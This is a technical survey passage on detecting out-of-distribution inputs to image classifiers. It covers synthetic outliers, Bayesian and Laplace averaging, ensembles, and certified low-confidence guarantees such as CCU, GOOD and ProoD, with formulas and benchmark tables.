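Image generators can now supply outliers that are close to the training data and more varied than an existing collection. RODEO starts from class names such as "screw", finds related words such as "nail", and adds descriptions of defects such as "broken screw". A diffusion model then changes training images towards these descriptions, and a filter removes results that still look in-distribution. Mirzaei and colleagues train the detector on the real images and the remaining generated ones, with adversarial changes to both. This method follows their theory closely, but the theory implies protection against distant outliers only in directions where the generator supplies nearby ones, and random pixels may lie in none of those directions.

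*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) inserts generated objects into photographs of roads and trains a detector to find them as it would find a car or a pedestrian. The test uses real photographs from a dataset not used in training, so it measures whether the training carries over to unseen inputs. Those inputs are unexpected objects in otherwise normal scenes, and detecting them is a different problem from detecting an image with no scene, such as uniform noise.

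Other methods generate outlier features directly instead of generating images. VOS, for example, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features and samples "virtual outliers" from its edges. According to *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), training then turns the energy score into a probability of being ID and pushes that probability towards 1 for real features and 0 for virtual outliers. This tightens the boundary around each class without any outside data. It can't help if the network maps noise to the same features as ankle boots, because a virtual outlier placed there would also train the detector to reject real boots.

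## Does accounting for uncertainty in the weights lower confidence on far inputs?

Training on outliers changes a network's single set of weights. Bayesian methods instead average the predictions of many sets of weights that fit the training images about equally well. These sets must give similar predictions for garments, but the training data doesn't force them to do so for inputs far from any garment. If their predictions differ there, averaging them lowers confidence without training on outliers.

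Kristiadi and colleagues proved that one form of averaging over possible weights keeps a two-class ReLU network from becoming certain far from the data. The method works well on noise scaled far beyond the normal pixel range, but its results on noise within that range are much less consistent.

### Three ways to average over networks

Bayes' rule gives each weight setting w a probability after seeing the training data D:

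p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

The prior p(w) is usually a bell curve centered at zero, and p(D | w) is high for weights that fit the training labels. The prediction for an input x is the average of p(y | x, w) over all weight settings, weighted by p(w | D). Real networks have too many weights for this average to be computed exactly, so common methods average over a limited set of networks.

The members of a deep ensemble differ because each starts training from different random weights. Monte Carlo dropout instead treats each random pattern of switched-off units as a different network. These networks share most of their weights, and Ulmer and Cinà cite evidence that methods like dropout produce only one kind of solution, while ensembles produce several.

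The Laplace approximation starts from one trained network and fits a bell curve around its weights, with covariance

Σ = (H + I/σ₀²)⁻¹

where H holds the second derivatives of the total training loss and σ₀² is the variance of the prior. Suppose σ₀² is 1. A weight for which the loss has a curvature of 99 gets a variance of 1/100, while a weight that doesn't affect the training loss at all keeps its full variance of 1. A cheaper version, last-layer Laplace, does this for the last layer only and leaves the features fixed.

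Averaging the predictions of several networks mixes disagreement between them with ordinary ambiguity. An average of 60% "coat" and 40% "bag" can come from three networks that assign probability 1 to "coat" and two that assign probability 1 to "bag", or from five networks that all give the 60/40 split. Mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, separates the two cases. It is 0.67 nats in the first case and zero in the second.

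### Why confidence levels off

With two classes, the network needs only one logit, whose sign decides the class. Kristiadi and colleagues treat the logit as approximately linear in the weights near their trained values. A Gaussian distribution over the weights then gives a Gaussian distribution over the logit. Its mean m is the trained network's logit, and its variance is v = dᵀΣd, where d is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights. A standard approximation for the averaged confidence is

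confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = |m| / √(1 + πv/8)

As a increases, the input ax eventually stays in one linear region, where m = a(u · x) + c. Both u and c depend on the weights, so d has one part that grows in proportion to a and one that stays constant. The variance is quadratic in d, so it grows with a². Its square root grows with a, as the mean does, so z approaches a constant instead of growing without limit.

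If the mean is 0.5a and the variance is 0.25a², then as a grows, z approaches 0.5 / √(0.25π/8), or about 1.60, and confidence approaches 83%.

There is a more direct way to see this. The standard deviation is also 0.5a, so the mean is always one standard deviation above zero, and about 84% of the weight settings favour the first class at any scale. Far from the data, each setting is almost certain of its own answer, so averaging amounts to a vote of 84 to 16. (The approximation accounts for the one-point difference.)

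The limit can still be very close to 100%. It is 99.97% with a variance of 0.01a² instead of 0.25a². Kristiadi and colleagues prove that raising the prior variance σ₀² lowers confidence, but this also lowers confidence on ID images. They chose σ₀² to balance a good fit on held-out ID images against low confidence on uniform noise, so the noise in their tests was not an entirely new kind of input.

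The proof also covers last-layer Laplace. It holds for any Gaussian over the weights that varies in every direction, so it doesn't depend on Bayes' rule. On toy data, Kristiadi and colleagues replaced the fitted Gaussian with one that was equally wide in all directions. Confidence still levelled off below 100%, but the predictions near the training data lost their structure.

### Enlarged noise and adversarial noise

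The proof covers two classes, but Kristiadi and colleagues tested networks with 10 and 100 classes. They used uniform noise multiplied by 2,000, on which ordinary networks had scored AUROCs below 12%. They also made adversarial noise within the valid pixel range by taking 40 steps that raised the ordinary network's confidence. The table gives AUROCs in percent for two kinds of Laplace approximation.

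| Training data | Enlarged noise, last layer | Enlarged noise, all layers | Adversarial noise, last layer | Adversarial noise, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9.6 | 97.3 | 5.3 | 69.2 |
| SVHN | 99.6 | 94.0 | 32.5 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.9 | 84.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

On the colour datasets, changing only the last layer nearly solved the problem of enlarged noise. This last-layer version took 1.7 seconds to predict the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network and 151 seconds for the all-layer version.

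On MNIST, last-layer Laplace still averaged 99.9% confidence on enlarged noise. Kristiadi and colleagues suspect that the fitted variances were too small, as in the 99.97% example.

Both versions failed to detect adversarial noise on the colour datasets, even though the noise was optimised against only the ordinary network. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the limit and puts no useful bound on confidence at a particular valid image. Training on noise can partly address this weakness. A CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET had an AUROC of 83.1% on adversarial noise but 0.0% on enlarged noise. Adding last-layer Laplace raised the AUROC on enlarged noise to 100.0% and left the AUROC on adversarial noise almost unchanged.

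### Cubic variance and a limit of 50%

Averaging could remove the remaining confidence if the variance grew faster than a². *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2021) traces the variance's quadratic growth to the finite number of ReLU units. Once an input has passed the point where the last unit switches on or off, moving it further adds no new source of uncertainty.

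The extension adds infinitely many ReLU units with random weights, spaced evenly along each input axis. A unit that switches on at position c outputs a − c at position a, so its random weight contributes a variance proportional to (a − c)². Adding up all the units that have switched on by then gives

∫₀ᵃ (a − c)² dc = a³/3

The extra units have an average output of zero, so m still grows in proportion to a, while √v grows with a^1.5. Their ratio z shrinks like 1/√a, and confidence falls to 50%. For K classes it falls to 1/K. Adding 0.01a³ to the variance in the earlier example gives:

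| Scale a | Single network | Quadratic variance | With cubic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 82% | 79% |
| 100 | 100% | 83% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 83% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 83% | 52% |

Because a³ is tiny near zero, the extension hardly affects ordinary images and needs no retraining. For the same reason, it barely affects ordinary noise when applied only to pixels, so Kristiadi and colleagues also apply it to the activations of the hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may be further from the training data. They centre the pixels and activations on their training averages before computing the added variance, so the variance depends on distance from the average, not from the nearest training image. An image identical to the pixel average of the training images would get no added variance from the pixel term, even if it looked unlike all of them.

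On noise multiplied by 2,000, the extension lowered the average confidence of an all-layer Laplace network from 64.5% to 29.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 27.5% on SVHN. The theoretical limit is 10%, but each prediction averaged only ten random samples. The variance is so large that each sample assigns almost all its probability to an essentially random class. The most frequent class among ten random picks gets 27.5% of them on average, so the confidence above 10% probably comes from using so few samples.

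### Noise within the normal range

The extension paper also tested unscaled noise and Fashion-MNIST images. Neither paper by Kristiadi and colleagues trained a classifier on Fashion-MNIST, so it appears only as OOD data. The table gives FPR95 in percent, and "Laplace" refers to the last-layer version. The extension's settings come only from ID images.

| Training data | OOD images | Ordinary | Ensemble | Laplace | Laplace with extension |
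|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| SVHN | Uniform noise | 14.0 | 3.8 | 12.5 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 26.2 | 86.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | 55.8 | 94.9 | 47.0 | 24.0 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 26.8 | 11.3 | 19.1 | 1.3 |
| SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | 21.9 | 20.0 | 21.5 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 45.3 | 44.1 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
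| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 60.8 | 59.6 | 58.6 | 58.6 |

The first row is doubtful because the ordinary MNIST network's AUROC on this noise was 0.1%, while Meinke and Hein measured 95.2% with the same architecture. The two groups' AUROCs differ by at most 0.1 points on the three colour datasets. The MNIST noise may have had a different pixel scale, in which case that row belongs with the enlarged noise.

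In the other rows, Laplace always did at least slightly better than the ordinary network. The gain was large for noise on CIFAR-10 and small in most other cases. The extension added a large gain only for noise on CIFAR-100 and for garments on MNIST and SVHN.

Kristiadi and colleagues improved the extension further by tuning it on smoothed noise. For CIFAR-10, this cut the share of garment images accepted from 34.5% to 16.4%. But it also raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy on ID images from 3.6% to 12.5%.

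The ensemble rejected most noise on SVHN but accepted far more than the single network on both CIFAR datasets. Meinke and Hein had found a similar failure on CIFAR-100. The largest class probability of an average never exceeds the average of the members' largest probabilities, so averaging can't have raised confidence. The CIFAR-10 ensemble's mean confidence on noise was 73.9%, so its members must have averaged at least that much, while the single network averaged 64.7%. The members were evidently more confident about noise than the single network, and they agreed too much for averaging to remove the difference. Averaging may still have contributed to the failure by lowering confidence on real photographs, which lowers the threshold for accepting an image.

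### Constant uncertainty far from the data

Ulmer and Cinà are much more pessimistic about averaging because they proved that four common uncertainty scores converge to fixed values as one input value grows. The proof covers any finite set of ReLU networks and assumes that, in each network's outermost region, every logit changes at least slightly as that value grows.

This result is consistent with the 83% limit from Kristiadi and colleagues, which is also a constant score. Ulmer and Cinà prove that uncertainty levels off, but not that it does so at a low value. Kristiadi and colleagues give an upper bound on the confidence once it levels off, for two classes and under their approximation. Ulmer and Cinà's theorem also applies to Laplace predictions computed from sampled networks, since each sample is an ordinary ReLU network. It doesn't apply to the infinite-feature extension, whose added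 variance keeps growing with the input.

A detector can reject far inputs even if their score is constant, as long as the score falls on the right side of the threshold. The disagreement arises because Ulmer and Cinà expect uncertainty to keep rising as an input moves away. With a threshold of 90%, a detector would reject an input whose confidence levels off at 83% and accept one that levels off at 95%. Neither theorem determines which case is more common.

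In experiments on two interlocking crescents of points, Ulmer and Cinà found that dropout and an ordinary ensemble both had large open regions of constant uncertainty. These regions were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ. They acknowledge that detection could succeed when the networks are diverse enough, and list Kristiadi and colleagues' approach as a possible remedy.

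Charpentier and colleagues' test on unscaled images supports the point about diversity. Their Fashion-MNIST ensemble failed to detect these images when they used its averaged probabilities as the score, but did much better when they used the disagreement among its members.

### Would exact Bayesian inference be enough?

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that even exact inference need not detect OOD inputs, so crude approximations may not be the only cause of the mixed results. For example, if there are only two candidate functions, which differ at every input, and the training data rule out one of them, no uncertainty remains anywhere, including far from the data.

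The outcome therefore depends on which functions are plausible under the prior. Some priors do lower confidence on far inputs. One example is a Gaussian process with a radial basis function kernel, in which the outputs at two inputs are related only if the inputs are close together. After one exact observation, the uncertainty at distance r from it is 1 − e^(−r²/l²) times its original value, where l is the kernel's length scale. This factor is 63% at a distance of l and 99.99% at 3l.

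The kernel for an infinitely wide ReLU network depends on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. D'Angelo and Henning computed exact predictions with such kernels on toy data, and the uncertainty did not reflect where the training points were. Networks of ordinary width behaved similarly under a more accurate sampling method. D'Angelo and Henning also argue that a prior that helps a network generalise to new inputs can make it too certain about OOD inputs.

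### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recently, Raina and Schmah (2025) found a clear benefit when training data are scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, they trained small networks on at most a few thousand handwritten digits and tested them on Fashion-MNIST. Both scores in the table are entropies, and the Bayesian one is computed from the average prediction of 500 sampled networks. All values are in percent.

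| Training digits | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Bayesian | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.4 | 83.1 | 84.2 | 92.6 |
| 1,000 | 68.0 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 95.2 |
| 5,000 | 79.3 | 94.2 | 97.0 | 97.9 |

With 500 digits, the Bayesian network was also much more accurate, so part of the benefit may come from a better classifier. That is less likely with 5,000 digits, where the accuracies are close but the AUROCs still differ by 15 points.

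The benefit nearly disappeared when Raina and Schmah used pretrained networks on CIFAR-10. On texture photographs, the AUROC was 95.9% for the ordinary network and 96.9% for the Bayesian one. Mutual information, which is meant to isolate disagreement among the sampled networks, reached only 56.4%. Pretraining may be the reason, because the prior kept all the sampled networks close to the same pretrained weights, which limited how much their predictions could differ.

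None of these OOD sets was noise, and other recent Bayesian work also focuses on more structured inputs. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) trains Bayesian networks on Fashion-MNIST and uses handwritten Japanese characters as its OOD images. *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025) blends pairs of digits and finds the highest uncertainty near the midpoint of the blend, where the image still consists entirely of pen strokes.

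Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, describes Bayesian learning as a "best-effort method" whose reliability is only empirical. To improve OOD detection, Huang trains Bayesian networks to be less confident on a set of unlabelled outliers, which again requires choosing the outliers.

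## Can low confidence far from the data be guaranteed?

Yes, for inputs far enough away, and one older kind of classifier has this property without any special training. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, which score an input by its distance from the training images. The logit for class k is

f_k(x) = Σ α_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

where x_l is a training image, α_kl is a learned weight and γ sets how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. Far from every training image, all the exponentials are close to zero. All K logits are then close to zero too, and a softmax over K equal logits gives each class a probability of 1/K.

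Hein and colleagues also work out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training image, and let A be the largest total difference between two classes' weights, added up over the training images. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log( A / log(1 + Kε) )

This holds because two logits can differ by at most A · e^(−γr²). The condition keeps this difference below log(1 + Kε), so no class can get a confidence above (1 + Kε)/K. With ten classes, ε = 0.01, A = 100 and γ = 1, confidence is at most 11% beyond a distance of 2.64. Making the weights ten times larger only increases that distance to 3.04.

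The bound doesn't make RBF networks good image classifiers, because a good classifier must also be confident about images of new garments, which may be far from every training image in pixel distance. Hein and colleagues described proving a similar result for neural networks as a very important open problem.

### Adding density models to a classifier

Meinke and Hein did so a year later with CCU, short for "certified certain uncertainty". It has three parts:

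1. An ordinary neural network gives class probabilities on the assumption that the image is ID.
2. A Gaussian mixture, the sum of 100 bell curves, models the density of ID images.
3. A second mixture, with curves at least twice as wide, models the density of outliers from Tiny Images.

Bayes' rule combines them. CCU treats the two sources as equally likely beforehand and gives every class a probability of 1/K if the image is an outlier. If c is the network's confidence and ρ is the ID density divided by the outlier density, the combined confidence is

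(c · ρ + 1/K) / (ρ + 1)

With ten classes and a network that is 100% confident, the combined confidence is 0.101/1.001, or about 10.1%, if ρ is 0.001. It is 55% if ρ is 1 and 99.9% if ρ is 1,000. The combination never changes which class ranks highest, so it does not lower accuracy by itself, although training the three parts together can.

The outlier curves must be wider because the wider curve always wins at a large enough distance. Suppose each mixture had a single curve in 784 dimensions, with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2. At distance r from the centre,

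ρ = 2⁷⁸⁴ · e^(−3r²/8)

The ratio is enormous at the centre, falls to 1 at a distance of 38.1 and reaches 0.001 at 38.3. This abrupt switch lies between 28 and 56, the distances of typical samples from the two curves. If the outlier curve were the narrower of the two, ρ would grow with distance instead, and CCU would rely on the network most far from the data, where the network's confidence is least reliable.

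Meinke and Hein prove two guarantees. The first gives, for any ε above zero, an explicit distance beyond which no class gets a probability above (1 + ε)/K. This distance depends on the mixtures and the training images, not on the network, so the guarantee holds however overconfident the ReLU network becomes.

The second guarantee covers every point in a ball of radius R around a given image:

confidence ≤ (1/K) · (1 + Kb) / (1 + b)

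Here b is an upper limit on ρ inside the ball. Its calculation assumes that the image has moved R closer to every ID centre and R further from every outlier centre. Usually no single point does both, so b is higher than the largest ρ in the ball. Keeping confidence below 11% with ten classes requires b below 0.011, so one can increase R until b reaches that value.

### The worst case around 200 noise images

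Meinke and Hein used the second guarantee to build a hard test. They drew 200 uniform noise images and found the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times the minimum. They then searched each ball for the image that a method scored as most familiar, using 500 steps from each of 50 starting points. They counted the method as fooled if that image scored as more familiar than the median ID image. The table shows the results for Fashion-MNIST, in percent.

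| Method | Test error | Searches that fooled it | AUROC on the images found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 4.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5.8 | 72.5 | 47.1 |
| Evidential learning | 5.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 4.9 | 100.0 | 0.4 |
| GAN | 5.7 | 99.0 | 39.5 |
| ODIN | 4.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 4.8 | 100.0 | 18.8 |
| Outlier exposure | 5.7 | 100.0 | 35.7 |
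| ACET | 4.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| CCU | 4.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

All ten methods had ranked random draws of the same noise below at least 93% of garment images. ACET, which trains on altered outliers, did as well as CCU here, but 3.0% of searches on SVHN and 3.5% on CIFAR-100 fooled it. Only CCU passed on all five datasets. Its test error was 0.1 points higher than with ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST and 2.6 points higher on CIFAR-100.

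The test favours CCU, which could not fail because Meinke and Hein searched only regions where its confidence was already certified to be low. The other methods were tested on regions shaped by CCU's own distance measure. Some of the images found were quite far from the original noise, though none of the regions contained a training or test image.

For Fashion-MNIST, the perfect AUROC doesn't depend on how well the search worked. CCU's lowest confidence on any test image was 28.8%, above the 11% limit, so every test image must get higher confidence than every point in the 200 balls. On CIFAR-10, 5.3% of the test images fell below the limit, so the guaranteed AUROC is 94.7%.

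### Guarantees for small changes to each pixel

CCU scales pixel distances by how much the training images vary in each direction, as the Mahalanobis detector does with features. A change of the same size can count up to 1,000 times more in one direction than in another, so a ball under this distance is very long in some directions and very thin in others.

This makes the guarantee nearly useless against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* converts CCU's confidence limits to cover per-pixel changes of up to 0.3 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. Even for uniform noise, the resulting limits were higher than CCU's highest confidence on any ID test image. Actual attacks on uniform noise still failed, so the detector was more robust there than its guarantee showed.

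The same paper introduces GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), which tracks how far small pixel changes can move each activation. If one pixel is between 0.4 and 0.6 and another is between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that computes twice the first minus the second must be between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives an upper limit on the final confidence, and GOOD trains the network to lower that limit on outliers.

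The limits are always valid but can be loose, because the calculation ignores how units vary together. If two units both copy the first pixel, their difference is always zero, but the calculated limits are −0.2 and 0.2. The limits get looser with depth, which restricts GOOD to fairly shallow networks.

The paper uses Fashion-MNIST as OOD data for a network trained on MNIST, and doesn't train a network on Fashion-MNIST itself. The table shows the MNIST network's AUROCs in percent. The "attacked" AUROC is measured after a search for confident mistakes that changes each pixel value by at most 0.3. The "guaranteed" AUROC is calculated from the proven upper limits on confidence.

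| OOD images | Unaltered | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Grey CIFAR-10 photographs | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100.0 | 96.5 | 78.0 |
| Handwritten letters | 99.0 | 53.8 | 3.3 |

An ordinary network had no useful guarantee, and its AUROC was 98.0% on unaltered garments and 34.2% on attacked ones. GOOD's guarantee gets weaker as the OOD images become more like digits, and it is almost useless for letters. This is partly unavoidable, since changes of 0.3 are large and some letters already look like digits.

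GOOD's accuracy on MNIST was 98.7%, compared with 99.4% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, applying the worst-case loss to every outlier also lowered confidence on real photographs. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 images fell to 70.0%, from 84.3% with ordinary training. Applying the loss to only the easiest 80% of outliers raised the AUROC to 85.6%, but the guaranteed AUROC was 42.3%.

### Separating the guarantee from the classifier

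Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, object that GOOD's accuracy of about 91% on CIFAR-10 is far below that of the best classifiers, and that its network uses more memory than a 50-layer ResNet. Their method, ProoD, leaves the classifier alone and gives the guarantee to a separate small network. That network estimates the probability q(x) that an image is ID, and the combined class probabilities are

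p(y|x) = q(x) · p(y|x, ID) + (1 − q(x)) / K

This is CCU's formula with a trained network in place of the two mixtures. If the small network's output q provably stays below 0.2 near some outlier, confidence with ten classes can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10, or 28%, even if an attacker drives the classifier's own confidence to 100%. The classifier can be any depth, because only the small network needs certified limits.

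ProoD also addresses very large inputs. Unlike a standard classifier, it requires all of the small network's output weights to be negative. ReLU features are never negative, so a growing feature can only lower q.

Meinke and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy or of ordinary OOD detection. But the small network tends to give real images a low q as well, and they correct this by adding a constant to its logit, which weakens the guarantee. Adding 3 multiplies the odds by about 20, which would raise the 28% limit in the example to 85%. The detector can still work if real images score above 85%. Like CCU and GOOD, the method also needs a set of outliers.

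### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Rashid and colleagues wanted to avoid modelling densities. Their method, PreLoad, adds an "other" class to an ordinary network and trains it on outlier photographs. This class's logit is a positively weighted sum of the squared features, plus a constant. Along a line away from the data, the "other" logit grows with the square of the distance, while ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to the distance.

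Suppose a network has a single feature h, a "bag" logit of 2h and an "other" logit of 0.1h² − 5. At h = 10 the logits are 20 and 5, and at h = 30 they are 60 and 85. The "other" logit becomes the larger of the two at about h = 22. Rashid and colleagues prove that the "other" logit eventually becomes the largest along almost every direction in a ReLU network, but they don't give a distance at which this must happen. In the example, the network is still almost certain of "bag" at h = 20.

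They trained small LeNet classifiers on Fashion-MNIST. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over five runs. "Plain extra class" is an "other" class with an ordinary logit, and "feature density" is DDU's score computed on the ordinary network's features.

| OOD images | Ordinary | Outlier exposure | Plain extra class | Feature density | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise × 10,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
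| Uniform noise | 91.9 | 11.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 | 0.0 |
| Smoothed noise | 25.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 89.6 | 0.0 |
| Grey CIFAR-10 photographs | 85.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 74.8 | 65.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 | 6.7 |

The theorem matters only in the first row. For valid images, the plain extra class did as well as PreLoad without any guarantee, so training on outliers explains the performance there. The feature-density score rejected all the enlarged noise but accepted most of the smoothed noise and grey photographs, so rejecting enlarged noise didn't ensure that it also rejected unfamiliar valid images.

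The ordinary Fashion-MNIST network also did badly on uniform noise. It accepted 91.9% of the noise inputs, while Meinke and Hein's AUROC for a larger network implies at most 62%.

Compared with ordinary training, PreLoad reduced accuracy from 92.7% to 92.3% on Fashion-MNIST and from 77.3% to 71.9% on CIFAR-100. Adding the extra class to an already trained network and then fine-tuning the network kept CIFAR-100 accuracy at 76.8%, but on Fashion-MNIST the fine-tuned version accepted 28.8% of the digits.

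*Natural Posterior Network* contains a similar theorem that needs no outliers. It averages the network's own prediction with a default, weighting the prediction by n, the evidence it derives from the density of the features:

(n₀ · default + n · prediction) / (n₀ + n)

In an invented example where n₀ is 10, the default is 10% per class and the network is 100% confident, evidence of 990 gives a final confidence of 99.1%, and evidence of 0.1 gives 10.9%.

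For almost every input to a ReLU network, the theorem guarantees that the feature density goes to zero as one multiplies the input by ever larger numbers, provided two conditions hold. The density must not change infinitely fast anywhere, and in every linear region the features must depend on the pixels in linearly independent ways. The second condition rules out networks whose features stop changing far away. According to the paper, realistic trained networks meet this condition, but it doesn't prevent a noise image with valid pixel values from having the same features as an ankle boot. CCU's mixtures don't have that weakness because they model the pixels directly.

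Cheng, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *PRESCRIBE*, extend this network to predict how switching genes on or off changes a cell. When the evidence is low, the prediction falls back on the untreated cell. They cite the theorem as a reason to trust the evidence score for unfamiliar genes. The theorem applies to inputs multiplied by a huge number, which does not describe an unfamiliar gene, so their tests are better support for the score. Filtering out low-confidence predictions improved accuracy by more than 3% over comparable methods.

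### What the guarantees leave out

None of these guarantees ensures that a detector accepts real garments. A classifier that assigns each class 10% for every image would satisfy all of them but be useless. GOOD has a milder version of this problem on CIFAR-10.

They also offer little for near-OOD inputs. CCU separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 94.2%, close to outlier exposure's 95.3%, but it didn't guarantee that result. Meinke and colleagues explain that Gaussian mixtures are too simple to describe complex images, so CCU can't certify anything near those images. In the GOOD paper, adversarial per-pixel changes to handwritten letters reduced CCU's AUROC on an MNIST task from 92.9% to 3.1%.

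Whether low confidence can be guaranteed depends on the distance measure, even for inputs that look nothing like the data. An all-black frame is typically 12.7 from a garment in pixel distance, while two garments can be 14.0 apart. CCU's measure may put the frame even closer, because it gives less weight to brightness, which varies a lot between garments. Low confidence is easier to guarantee on uniform noise because noise differs from garments in fine detail, which varies little between garments.

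### When detection is learnable

These guarantees concern particular models. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider algorithms in general. They show that whether any algorithm could learn to detect OOD inputs from ID examples alone depends on how the ID and OOD inputs are arranged.

Even if in-distribution (ID) and OOD inputs never overlap, a detector isn't guaranteed to work. OOD inputs could still lie arbitrarily close to ID ones, and no finite set of examples would show where the detector should stop accepting inputs. If half of all test inputs are OOD, every algorithm has at least one such case in which its expected error is 25% or more. This disproves a more optimistic conjecture that Fang and colleagues published in 2022.

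Detection becomes learnable if every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from every possible ID input. The algorithm accepts an input if it is within τ of some training example. By assumption, it never accepts an OOD input. It wrongly rejects ID inputs that are more than τ from every training example, but this error shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

The number of examples needed depends on the data. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no single number suffices for all ID distributions unless there is also a limit on how far apart ID inputs can be. Images have such a limit, because two valid 28-by-28 images are never more than 28 apart. But the number could still be enormous, since covering all such images with balls of radius 5 would take at least 10¹⁰⁵ balls. Images of garments occupy a tiny part of that space, so covering them takes far fewer balls, though nobody knows how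 many.

Uniform noise doesn't strictly meet the condition, since it could produce any image, including a boot. In practice, the rule with τ = 5 would still reject almost every noise image, because a noise image is typically at least 8.1 from any fixed image, including any training garment.

Near-OOD detection can be learnable too. Garov and Chaudhuri prove this for ID and OOD inputs that don't overlap, if the density of either kind changes smoothly enough and the algorithm knows how smoothly. Their rules for this case resemble the first rule, but use smaller balls or an estimate of the ID density.

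Blank frames show how hard it is to choose τ. A Fashion-MNIST image of a thin sandal is mostly black, so an all-black frame may be closer to it than another sandal is. A τ small enough to reject the frame could also reject many real sandals.
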